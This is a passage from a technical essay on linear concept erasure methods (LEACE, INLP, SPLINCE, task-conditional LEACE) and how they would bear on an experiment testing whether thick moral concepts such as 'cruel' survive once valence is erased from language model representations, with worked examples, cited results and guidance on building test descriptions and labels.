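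After mean projection or LEACE, each good act has the same vector as one of the bad acts. Mean projection sets the second number to zero, while LEACE sets it equal to the first number, which is a better guess at its original value because the two numbers are correlated.

This is why LEACE's projection is oblique. An orthogonal projection moves each point at right angles to a line, to the nearest point on it. Mean projection does this when it moves the acts straight down or up to the horizontal axis. LEACE also moves them straight down or up, but onto a diagonal line. The guardedness theorem fixes only the direction that an eraser must delete, not where the points land, so LEACE can place them according to the correlations in the data. If the vectors have a mean of zero and are already white, there are no correlations. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that projecting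 out the normalised mean difference is then the same edit as LEACE.

#### Ratings instead of classes

Valence labels are often numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 9. LEACE also works with these, using the same formula and the same condition, Cov(X, Z) = 0. The guarantee is narrower for numeric labels because it covers only squared error. No linear regression can predict the ratings with lower squared error than always guessing the mean rating.

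Ratings and classes therefore lead to different erasures. Even when covariance with the rating is zero, acts rated above 5 can still have a different mean vector from acts rated below 5. Information about how extreme a rating is can also remain. Murders and rescues might still differ from posting a letter, as long as the differences at the two ends of the scale cancel out in the covariance. Researchers can deal with this by giving LEACE several labels at once, such as the rating and a good-or-bad class, or by treating each of the nine ratings as a class.

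Erasing each additional label can remove another dimension. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* contains an extreme case, in which the label is itself a vector with as many numbers as the one being edited.

In that 2026 paper's example, the only linear edit that satisfies the condition sets every vector to zero, even though some of the covariances are small. A few valence labels in a space of 2,048 dimensions are far from this limit, but a long list of emotional and evaluative ratings would remove correspondingly more.

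#### Using the labels during the edit

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only to fit the eraser, which can then edit vectors for unlabelled acts. If every act has a label, a variant called Oracle LEACE makes an even smaller change. It regresses the vectors on the labels and keeps what the regression can't explain:

x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − E[Z]),

where Σ_XZ is the covariance between vectors and labels, and Σ_ZZ is the covariance of the labels. With two classes, this subtracts the class mean from each vector and adds back the overall mean. Researchers would have valence labels for every act in the thick-concept experiment, so they could use it. But the edit then depends on the label, and good and bad acts move by different amounts. A nonlinear classifier might in principle detect the shift itself, so ordinary LEACE seems the safer choice.

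### How much else disappears

*LEACE* compares the two methods on BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, using 18 tags such as "noun" and "verb". A classifier for 18 classes has 18 lists of weights, so each round of INLP can remove 18 dimensions. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, almost half the total, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, because the mean vectors of 18 classes can differ in at most 17 independent directions.

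These numbers matter because losing many dimensions may by itself make a model perform worse. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) tested this by comparing each eraser with the removal of an equal number of random directions. They erased three kinds of grammatical label from BERT's vectors and measured how accurately the model still predicted words. Without any edit, its accuracy was 94.12%.

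| Erased label | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |

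For the two larger sets of labels, INLP reduced accuracy less than random removal did. We therefore can't tell from its huge drops in accuracy whether BERT relies on grammar, since deleting that many directions would ruin the model anyway. With LEACE, random removal barely affected accuracy, so the larger drop after erasure is evidence that the grammatical information mattered.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also put the correct labels back into the edited vectors. If an eraser had removed only the labels, this should have restored the model's performance. After LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three kinds of label, but after INLP it reached only 87% for grammatical relations. Mean projection did about as well as LEACE on both tests.

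A researcher who used INLP on valence could easily mistake this kind of damage for collapse. If a probe for *cruel* failed after hundreds of projections, the cause might be the number of dimensions lost. Kumar and colleagues have shown that INLP can also harm information unrelated to the label. LEACE removes a single dimension for a good-or-bad label, which largely rules out the number of lost dimensions as an explanation, but it could still damage information that shares the deleted direction.

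### Preserving a second concept

LEACE minimises the overall change to the vectors, without regard to what researchers want to use them for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed an eraser that also protects a chosen label. They call it SPLINCE (SPLICE in one version of the paper). If Z is the label to erase and Y is the label to protect, the edit P must satisfy two conditions:

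PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change to the vectors that meets two conditions. The first is linear guardedness for Z, as in LEACE. The second is that the covariance between the vectors and Y stays exactly the same. Such an edit exists only if the covariances with Y and Z point in different directions, since an edit cannot both delete and preserve the same direction.

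The methods can differ greatly in how much they preserve of a label correlated with the erased one. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from biographies while protecting the label "professor", using data in which the two labels matched 90% of the time. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared covariance with "professor". Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which for a two-class label is the same as mean projection, kept 0.1%. SPLINCE kept all of it because it is designed to do so.

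SPLINCE may have to distort the vectors to do this. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that if a linear edit preserves one direction exactly and deletes another, it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. This minimum is 2.3 at a similarity of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

#### Why the choice of eraser may not affect the probe

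Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLINCE often makes no difference to a newly trained linear classifier. It may therefore add little to the thick-concept experiment, where valence would be the label to erase and cruelty the label to protect.

The kernel of an edit is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and its range is the set of vectors it can produce. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE have different ranges but the same kernel, which consists of the directions in which the representations covary with the erased label. The theorem is that if two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers trained from scratch after each one make identical predictions. It applies when training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the loss has a unique minimum.

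To see why, call the projections A and B. If A sends two vectors to the same point, their difference is in the kernel. The kernel is the same for B, so B also sends them to a single point. Each output of A therefore corresponds to exactly one output of B, and an invertible linear map F connects them:

Bx = F(Ax).

A classifier that applies weights θ to Ax gives the same scores as one that applies (F⁻¹)ᵀθ to Bx, so the two projections allow the same predictions. In the four-act example, mean projection produced points such as (1, 0) and LEACE produced points such as (1, 1). The second number adds no information in either case, so a classifier can do equally well with both.

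For step 5 of the experiment, this means that an unregularised linear probe for *cruel* would perform the same after LEACE, mean projection or SPLINCE, if all three used the same two-class valence labels. It also means that some linear information about cruelty is almost guaranteed to survive in the data used to fit the eraser. SPLINCE keeps a non-zero covariance with cruelty, so by the guardedness theorem some linear predictor must beat a constant guess, and the same must then be true after LEACE. The only exception is when the difference in means between cruel and other acts lies exactly along the deleted direction. Researchers therefore need to measure how well the probe does on new acts, because beating a constant guess on the data used for fitting would show very little.

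The range does matter if training includes regularisation, as it often does in practice. When gender and profession were strongly correlated, regularised classifiers predicted "professor" better after SPLINCE than after LEACE or SAL, but the advantage disappeared as Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty. A thick-concept experiment should therefore report the penalty's strength, because it could make two equivalent erasers appear to differ.

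The range also matters if nobody retrains the classifier, as when researchers edit a language model's vectors and let the model continue. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove Llama models' stereotyped associations between professions and "he" or "she" while keeping factual ones, such as that between "waitress" and "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE and 5.9 after SAL, but rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE. So preserving the covariance made the model rely on the factual association more than before.

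### Erasing at every layer

In the basic version of the experiment, researchers edit vectors from one layer and train a probe on them. They might also want the model itself to classify acts as cruel or not cruel after losing valence information. Editing one layer may not be enough for this, because later layers are nonlinear and could turn any remaining valence information into a new linear signal.

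Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* also introduced, applies LEACE at every layer:

1. Run the texts through the model up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
2. Edit those vectors immediately.
3. Feed the edited vectors into the next layer, fit a new eraser to the result, and edit again.
4. Continue to the last layer.

An edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer, so the erasers are fitted in sequence, each with the earlier ones switched on. Each eraser is then fitted to the vectors it will edit. If all the erasers were instead fitted on the unedited model and switched on together, the one at layer 10 would be fitted to equalise the class means of the original vectors. The edits at layers 1 to 9 would change those vectors, and the new class means might still differ in other directions after erasure.

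Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table gives the results in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the random control, they removed the same number of random directions at each layer. The last row is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
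|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had little effect, so the models depended heavily on the directions that encoded part of speech. SAL damaged every model more than LEACE did, although both methods achieve linear guardedness. A researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

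Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than token frequencies alone. Such a model could not give a meaningful answer about whether an act was cruel. Erasing valence might do less damage, because predicting text may depend less on valence than on part of speech, and erasing a two-class label would remove only one direction per layer instead of up to 17. Researchers would still need to check that the scrubbed model could answer ordinary questions before interpreting its answers about cruelty.

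Oblique projections can lengthen vectors, and during scrubbing, the lengths grew from layer to layer in some models until the calculation broke down. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with SAL, whose orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. Any such blend still achieves linear guardedness, because a weighted average of two edits that each delete the covariance with the label also deletes it.

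## What erasure does to a concept correlated with valence

Nearly all cruel acts are bad, so an eraser that removes badness may also remove much of what identifies cruelty. How much remains depends on the eraser and on the other acts in the sample.

### Cruel, rude and kind acts

Suppose each act's vector has only two numbers. The first, h, is 1 if someone knowingly inflicted suffering and 0 if not. The second, v, is the act's valence, +1 for good acts and −1 for bad ones. The sample contains three kinds of act.

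| Kind of act | Share of the sample | h | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| Rude | 1/4 | 0 | −1 |
| Kind | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |

In this sample, h alone picks out the cruel acts, so *cruel* has a descriptive counterpart, as Hare would expect. If an eraser deleted v and left h unchanged, a classifier could still identify every cruel act.

LEACE and mean projection delete a different direction, the difference between the mean vectors of the good and bad acts. The good acts have a mean of (0, 1). Half of the bad acts are cruel, so the bad acts have a mean of (1/2, −1). The difference is (−1/2, 2). This is mostly valence, but it includes some suffering, because the bad acts in this sample involve more suffering than the good ones. Moving a point along this direction lowers 4h by exactly as much as it raises v, so the one quantity that stays the same is

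u = 4h + v.

Cruel acts have u = 3, kind acts have u = 1 and rude acts have u = −1. The bad acts (cruel and rude) average (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the same as the kind acts, as linear guardedness requires. LEACE and mean projection place the edited points on different lines, but both keep only u.

Cruelty survives erasure because a cut-off at u = 2 separates the cruel acts from all the others. Valence survives too, but the usual test, a logistic probe trained to predict valence from u, does not detect it, because the best fit gives every act the same score. Classifying an act as good whenever u is above 0 is right 75% of the time, with errors only on the cruel acts. Classifying it as good only when u is between 0 and 2 is right every time. A linear probe in step 4 of the experiment would therefore fail to detect valence, even though a nonlinear classifier could recover all of it from the same vectors.

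The successful probe for cruelty also depends on a quantity, u, that contains valence. Rude and kind acts differ only in v, but they have different values of u. Oddly, a kind act now looks more like a cruel act than a rude act does.

### The same acts after INLP

INLP gives the opposite result on this sample. Suppose it uses a max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary in the widest gap between the two classes. That gap runs along v from the rude acts at (0, −1) to the kind acts at (0, 1), so the first classifier uses v alone. The first projection then removes v and leaves only h, with the cruel acts at 1 and all the others at 0.

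An ideal eraser would give that result, but INLP continues for as long as a new classifier can beat guessing. Half of the acts are good, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A classifier that calls acts with h = 1 bad and all others good is right 75% of the time. INLP therefore removes h as well, which puts every act at (0, 0), and classifiers can no longer identify the cruel acts.

So with the same acts and the same labels, a researcher would report that *cruel* survives LEACE but collapses after INLP. *Cruel* has a descriptive counterpart in this sample, so the collapse is not evidence that it lacks one. h predicts valence only because cruel acts are bad. If at least half of the acts in a sample are good, any linear score that identifies the cruel acts also predicts valence better than guessing, and INLP must remove it before stopping.

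*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that INLP can also go wrong in its first round, even under conditions that should favour it. The proof assumes that the vector has separate features for the main task and the concept to be erased, and that the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. A max-margin classifier for the concept will still give some weight to the task features if they help separate the examples nearest the boundary, because this widens the margin.

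In the example above they don't help, because rude and kind acts have the same h. But if rude acts cause a little suffering, with h = 0.2, the widest gap is slightly slanted, and the classifier's weights are proportional to (−0.1, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves h + 0.1v, a mixture of suffering and valence. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection either mixes the two sets of features in this way or damages the task features directly, and that later projections cannot repair this. Further rounds keep shortening the vectors and may eventually reduce them to zero.

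They tested this on classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the erased concept, so that the classifiers did not use the concept at all. Removing it should then make no difference to their accuracy. They also varied how often the task label and the concept label matched, from 50% of the time (no correlation) upwards.

| Dataset | Main task | Erased concept | Accuracy of the main classifier after INLP |
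|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Fell to 50%, which is guessing, and fell faster at higher correlations |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" | Fell to guessing at every correlation above zero |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Fell below 60% when the labels were correlated |
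| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Fell below 60% when the labels were correlated |

Kumar and colleagues kept the main classifier fixed in these tests. The thick-concept experiment would train a new probe, which could do better unless INLP had removed everything.

Stopping INLP as soon as the main classifier gets worse is a common precaution, but it can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept being erased. In the synthetic data, when the labels matched 80% of the time, the classifier at that point was more sensitive to sentence length than before erasure. Changing the length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points. Likewise, stopping INLP when the probe for *cruel* begins to fail could produce a probe that relies more on valence than the original did.

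These results undermine a method called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept with INLP and infer from a drop in performance that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues saw performance drop sharply in classifiers that were not using the removed concept.

### Adding justified harm

The three kinds of act leave out cases like Putnam's surgeons, who knowingly caused pain but were not cruel. Suppose the sample also includes these justified harms, with h = 1 and v = +1, and each of the four kinds makes up a quarter of it.

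Half of the good acts and half of the bad acts now involve suffering. The means are (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1), so they differ by (0, 2), which is only valence. LEACE removes v and leaves h. Valence again can't be recovered with a linear probe, and this time it can't be recovered with a nonlinear one either, because h is 1 for half of each group.

Before erasure, the score h − v ranks every cruel act above every other act, for an AUC of 1. After erasure, the cruel acts and the justified harms both have h = 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. The cruel acts still rank above the rude and kind ones. Averaged over the three comparisons, the AUC for cruelty is

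(1 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.83.

After erasure, the probe's overall AUC is 0.83, but its AUC on cruel acts and justified harms alone is 0.5, which is chance. The probe can no longer distinguish cruelty from justified harm, such as surgery, although the overall AUC could suggest that the concept survived. A cruel act and a justified harm form a boundary pair when their descriptions are closely similar but their evaluations are opposite, and only one falls under the thick concept.

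In both samples, a quarter of the acts are cruel, half are bad and every cruel act is bad, so cruelty and badness are equally correlated. But in the four-way sample suffering no longer predicts valence, so LEACE can remove valence without affecting suffering.

### The balance rule

A rule connects the two samples for any linear score s computed from vectors of any dimension that linearly guard valence. It requires only that all the cruel acts are bad, that none of the good acts is cruel, and that the good and bad acts have the same mean score.

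Let c be the share of bad acts that are cruel. Suppose that the other bad acts have a mean score of m and that the cruel acts score d higher on average. Then

mean score of the bad acts = (1 − c)m + c(m + d) = m + cd.

Since the means are equal, the good acts also have a mean score of m + cd. The cruel acts therefore score above the good acts by only

(m + d) − (m + cd) = (1 − c)d.

In both samples c is 1/2, so the cruel acts must be twice as far from the rude acts as from the average good act. In the first sample the distances in u are 4 and 2, which LEACE achieves by moving the kind acts closer to the cruel ones. In the second sample the distances in h are 1 and 1/2, and nothing has to move, because half of the good acts do involve suffering.

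The same rule holds in reverse for *courageous*, if all courageous acts are good. If a share c of good acts are courageous, then after erasure the courageous acts score d above the other good acts but only (1 − c)d above the bad ones.

If c is 1, every bad act in the sample is cruel. This happens when the sample contains only cruel and kind acts, as when a dataset pairs each cruel act with a kind one. The labels "cruel" and "bad" then apply to the same acts, so an eraser that equalises the means for one equalises them for the other. After erasure, the choice of acts alone guarantees that a linear probe for cruelty fails on the fitting data, whatever cruelty is and however well the model represents it.

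Values of c just below 1 are nearly as bad. Suppose that scores within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, and that a probe separates cruel acts from other bad acts with an AUC of 0.95. Under the balance rule, its AUC for separating cruel acts from good ones is then 0.795 when half of the bad acts are cruel, and only 0.565 when nine in ten are. The second figure is close to guessing, although the probe still separates cruel acts from rude ones.

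#### Measured losses

The rule is a special case of a result from He and colleagues, who studied a privacy problem with the same structure. A hospital wants to share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung), but it also wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. Of the 19,237 X-rays in their data, 1,423 were of patients with a tube, and 1,253 of those also showed pneumothorax. The tube corresponds to badness, and pneumothorax corresponds to cruelty.

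After LEACE erased information about tubes, a linear classifier's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one accounted for 73% of the loss. The AUC for separating treated pneumothorax from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, while the AUC for untreated pneumothorax fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The comparison involving treated pneumothorax, which had the largest drop, corresponds to comparing cruel acts with good acts.

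These losses occurred mainly in linear classifiers. A small neural network lost only 0.021, because a nonlinear classifier can still use other differences between the groups when their means are equal. If researchers train both kinds of probe for *cruel*, the linear one could fail and the nonlinear one succeed whether or not cruelty has a descriptive shape.

He and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the loss before any erasure, using the shares of each kind of example and how well a classifier separates the task label within each group. Like the figures above, it assumes that scores are normally distributed. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, the average loss from comparisons between groups was between 0.011 and 0.014, depending on the model, and the predictions were off by about 0.003. On the X-rays, the formula predicted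 a loss of 0.146 and the measured loss was 0.128. The two differ because means that are equal in the fitting data are only roughly equal in new data. Researchers could use a similar calculation to estimate how much accuracy on *cruel* they should expect to lose from the make-up of their sample alone.

Other evidence links the size of the loss to the correlation. Holstege and colleagues varied how often toxic comments were in English, then erased language from the representations and tested classifiers for toxicity on data in which toxicity and language were unrelated. Accuracy after LEACE fell further behind accuracy after SPLINCE as the correlation grew. Their explanation is that strongly correlated labels tend to covary with the vectors in similar directions. In the first sample above, the mean difference between cruel and other acts has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the mean difference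 between bad and good acts.

### Why a working probe must still separate good from bad

The balance rule also implies that any linear score that still separates cruel acts from the rest on average must separate the other bad acts from the good ones on average. The other bad acts have a mean score of m and the good acts have a mean of m + cd. If c is above zero, these means are equal only when d is zero, and then the cruel acts have the same mean too.

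He and colleagues prove a more general version. If the task label and the erased label are correlated and the vectors linearly guard the erased label, a linear score that is informative about the task cannot have the same mean for both values of the erased label within each task class. Their proof assumes that all four combinations of the labels occur. A sample for *cruel* may contain no good cruel acts, but the conclusion still holds in that case, by the argument from the balance rule.

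They checked this on the X-rays by fitting LEACE to the same vectors they tested, which made the means exactly equal. A logistic classifier given the diagnosis could still detect tubes, with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups. These effects are small, but linear guardedness over the whole dataset had not removed them.

A probe for *cruel* can survive erasure without using leftover valence. The probe in the first sample does use it, since the rude and kind acts differ in nothing else. In the second sample, the remaining score is h, which contains no valence, and the good acts score higher than the rude ones because half of them involve suffering. The proof shows that good acts differ from other bad acts, but that difference may be purely descriptive.

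### Erasing valence separately within each class

One response is task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), proposed by He and colleagues, which equalises the means within each task class instead of over the whole dataset. For the X-rays, it equalises the mean representations of images with and without tubes among patients who have pneumothorax, and separately among those who don't. The eraser can therefore leave the part of the tube information that follows from the diagnosis.

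TC-LEACE preserved much more of the task information than LEACE did, with the linear classifier's AUC for pneumothorax at 0.865 compared with 0.731. The strongest attack recovered the tube information within each diagnosis about equally well after both methods (0.767 and 0.771). Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in INLP. In each round they trained the gender classifier on people from a single profession, because gender can be unpredictable over a whole dataset but still predictable among nurses.

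If all cruel acts are bad, valence does not vary among them, so TC-LEACE has nothing to remove within that class. It removes only the mean difference between good acts and bad acts that are not cruel. The table compares what each eraser leaves in the two samples, measured as a score along the one remaining direction.

| Act | LEACE, three kinds | TC-LEACE, three kinds | LEACE, four kinds | TC-LEACE, four kinds |
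|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that remains | 4h + v | h | h | 4h − v |
| Cruel | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Rude | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Justified harm | not in the sample | not in the sample | 1 | 3 |

With three kinds of act, TC-LEACE deletes v and leaves h, as an ideal eraser would, although h still predicts valence 75% of the time. With four kinds, it goes wrong because, among the acts that are not cruel, the good ones now involve more suffering than the bad ones, so the deleted direction again combines suffering and valence. The remaining score, 4h − v, ranks the cruel acts above the justified harms. Those two kinds differ only in v, so a probe could separate them only by using valence.

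TC-LEACE suits the hospital, which has already agreed to reveal the diagnosis and whatever follows from it. But in the thick-concept experiment, researchers want to remove the valence that comes with cruelty. An eraser that leaves it in place would make *cruel* appear to survive even on boundary pairs. SPLINCE, which protects the covariance with cruelty, doesn't help either, because it deletes the same direction as LEACE and so also leaves only 4h + v in the first sample.

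### A limit for every eraser

These results all concern linear erasers. Complete erasure would make the edited vectors statistically independent of valence, so no classifier of any kind could predict valence from them. It would also limit how well any classifier could detect cruelty, which is correlated with valence, so a stronger eraser may not give a cleaner test.

Take a detector that labels some acts as cruel. Suppose that it catches a share t of the cruel acts and wrongly labels a share f of the other bad acts. The share of all bad acts that it labels as cruel is

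ct + (1 − c)f,

which is at least ct. After complete erasure, the detector must label the same share of good acts as cruel, because otherwise its output would reveal something about valence. So it gives false alarms on at least ct of the good acts. If half of the bad acts are cruel, a detector that catches 90% of them must also label at least 45% of the good acts as cruel.

This is a form of a theorem from research on fairness. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier gives positive answers equally often in two groups, its error rates in the groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Cruelty has a base rate of c among bad acts and 0 among good acts, so the two error rates must add up to at least c. For the detector above, the sum is

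[c(1 − t) + (1 − c)f] + [ct + (1 − c)f] = c + 2(1 − c)f.

It reaches the minimum when the detector never mistakes another bad act for a cruel one.

Accuracy is an especially misleading measure here. If at least half of the acts are good, the detector gives at least as many false alarms as it catches cruel acts, so it can't be more accurate than always answering "not cruel". On such a sample, the concept would always seem to collapse after complete erasure if accuracy were the only measure.

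AUC gives a fuller picture. After complete erasure, the scores of good acts have the same distribution as the scores of bad acts. Comparing a cruel act with a random good act is then like comparing it with a random bad act. That act is itself cruel with probability c, in which case the comparison is a coin toss. If A is the AUC for cruel acts against other bad acts, the AUC for cruel acts against good acts is

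c/2 + (1 − c)A.

The table compares linear guardedness with complete erasure, using A = 0.95 as in the earlier calculation. The middle column again assumes normally distributed scores.

| Share of bad acts that are cruel | AUC, cruel against good, linear guardedness | AUC, cruel against good, complete erasure | Minimum share of good acts labelled cruel after complete erasure, if the detector catches 90% of cruel acts |
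|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.931 | 0.905 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.795 | 0.725 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.565 | 0.545 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |

The first sample shows how an eraser could reach the limit. The eraser would leave the cruel and rude acts where they are and move each kind act to one of those two points at random, with equal probability. Each point would then hold equal numbers of good and bad acts, so no classifier could predict valence better than chance. A detector could still identify every cruel act, but it would also label half of the kind acts as cruel.

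According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), no method of complete erasure can keep more information than the original vectors provide once the erased label is known. In the first sample, identifying an act as cruel, rude or kind takes 1.5 bits on average. Once the valence is known, a good act needs no further information and a bad act needs one bit, for an average of half a bit. So complete erasure has to destroy at least two thirds of the information, and the coin-toss eraser destroys exactly that much.

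In practice, strong erasure does destroy more of the other information in a representation when the sample is skewed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, developed a nonlinear eraser that aims at full independence. They used it to remove the author's race from vectors for tweets labelled happy or sad, and varied the mix of authors in each class. In one sample, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The more skewed the sample, the more sentiment information the eraser destroyed for a given reduction in information about race.

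Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and sentiment are related. Zhao and Gordon's theorem suggests another reason. If happy and sad tweets are equally common in the 80% version, then 80% of the tweets in one group are happy and 20% in the other. After complete erasure, the two groups' error rates within that sample must therefore add up to at least 60 percentage points.

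Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure can do less damage to a correlated concept in better models. When they erased gender from biographies, using the profession labels to guide the eraser, accuracy at predicting profession fell only a little with vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, much less than with vectors from the older BERT. They conclude that the loss may reflect what a particular model has learned and need not reflect a real connection between gender and profession. A more capable model might likewise represent suffering and valence more separately, but it could not lower the minimum of ct false alarms, which depends only on how many of the bad acts in the sample are cruel.

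## Choosing the texts, the valence labels and the test of survival

The mix of acts in the sample alone can determine whether *cruel* appears to survive erasure, so researchers need to choose the texts and labels, and decide what counts as survival, before they run a model. Most of the problems have already come up in studies of moral judgement and grammar in language models.

### Choosing the words

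In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) chose twelve thick adjectives for an experiment, including "cruel" and "courageous". They wanted common words that can describe behaviour and that philosophers often discuss. They paired opposites of similar evaluative intensity, such as "cowardly" and "courageous", and left out words whose evaluation many people reject, such as those about sexual morality. The same criteria would suit the erasure experiment.

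Willemsen and Reuter's results are also a reason to analyse *cruel* and *courageous* separately. They asked 779 people whether a speaker contradicts herself if, for example, she calls someone's behaviour rude but denies saying anything negative about it. On a scale from 1 to 9, the negative thick words averaged 7.29, about the same as plain contradictions such as a couch that isn't furniture (7.33). The positive words averaged only 5.98. One possible explanation they consider is that people can easily think of someone being too honest or too brave, but not of someone being cruel in a good way. If so, a sample for *courageous* could include a few courageous acts that people disapprove of, which would weaken the overlap with valence, while a sample for *cruel* could include hardly any cruel acts that people approve of.

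### Writing the descriptions

The descriptions must not contain the thick word, its synonyms or openly evaluative words such as "heartless" and "heroic", because a probe could then recognise the word and ignore the act. These six would do:

| | Description | Evaluation | Cruel? | Courageous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The medic cut into the prisoner's leg without anaesthetic to get the bullet out. | Good | No | No |
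| 2 | The medic cut into the prisoner's leg without anaesthetic to get the guards laughing. | Bad | Yes | No |
| 3 | She ran back into the burning house to fetch her neighbour's baby. | Good | No | Yes |
| 4 | She ran back into the burning house to fetch her neighbour's umbrella. | Bad | No | No |
| 5 | He put his own name on his colleague's report and sent it to the manager. | Bad | No | No |
| 6 | She drove her neighbour to the hospital every Tuesday for a year. | Good | No | No |

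The first two form a boundary pair for *cruel*, and the next two form one for *courageous*. The fifth is a bad act that is not cruel, and the sixth is a good act that is not courageous.

A probe could still score well by learning that babies go with courage and laughing guards with cruelty, so each phrase has to appear both in texts where the concept applies and in texts where it doesn't. In another item, the woman might fetch the baby from a house that isn't on fire, or the medic might tell a joke to make the guards laugh. The cruel acts also need to be as varied as the ones philosophers cite, including some that cause no physical pain, because if they all involved a knife, survival would show only that the model can detect knives.

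Researchers could copy how Liga and colleagues built their pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same number of tokens and differ in one to three of them. Moral and non-moral pairs use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions. To choose the non-moral pairs for rating, Liga and colleagues made 5,000 random draws and kept the one that best matched the moral pairs in length and in the size and position of the edit.

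They took this care because of problems with their earlier prompts. In one model, they had found 91 features (recurring patterns in the hidden states) that seemed to respond to moral content. But the features' average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the final word changed from "morally" to "typically", so they were mostly detecting that one word. A thick-concept experiment should likewise put every description in the same surrounding text.

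#### Who decides what is cruel

Liga and colleagues had five people rate 242 pairs without knowing which category each pair was written for. They kept a pair only if at least four raters chose the intended version as better and at least four saw the intended kind of standard in it. Moral pairs also needed a high median moral rating, and the others a low one. They set these criteria before collecting any ratings, and 227 pairs met them. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

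For the erasure experiment, one group of people should judge whether each act is cruel and a different group should judge whether it is good or bad. If the same people did both, someone who had just called an act cruel might feel obliged to rate it as bad.

Requiring four-out-of-five agreement is sensible for the main test, but discarding the disputed acts would bias the test towards finding survival. McDowell expects his outsider to go wrong on new cases, and some of those will be difficult even for competent speakers. Researchers could leave the disputed acts out of training and then check, before and after erasure, whether the probe's scores for them rise with the share of people who call each act cruel.

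### Choosing the valence labels

An eraser removes whatever its labels measure. The table shows how four common kinds of label would probably treat the two boundary pairs.

| Act | Word norms | Sentiment of the text | Approval of the act | Moral verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting to get the bullet out | Low, because of "bullet" | Negative | Approve | Right |
| Cutting to get the guards laughing | Higher, because of "laughing" | Negative or mixed | Disapprove | Wrong |
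| Running in for the baby | High, because of "baby" | Mixed | Approve | Right |
| Running in for the umbrella | Middling | Mixed | Disapprove | Foolish, but not wrong |

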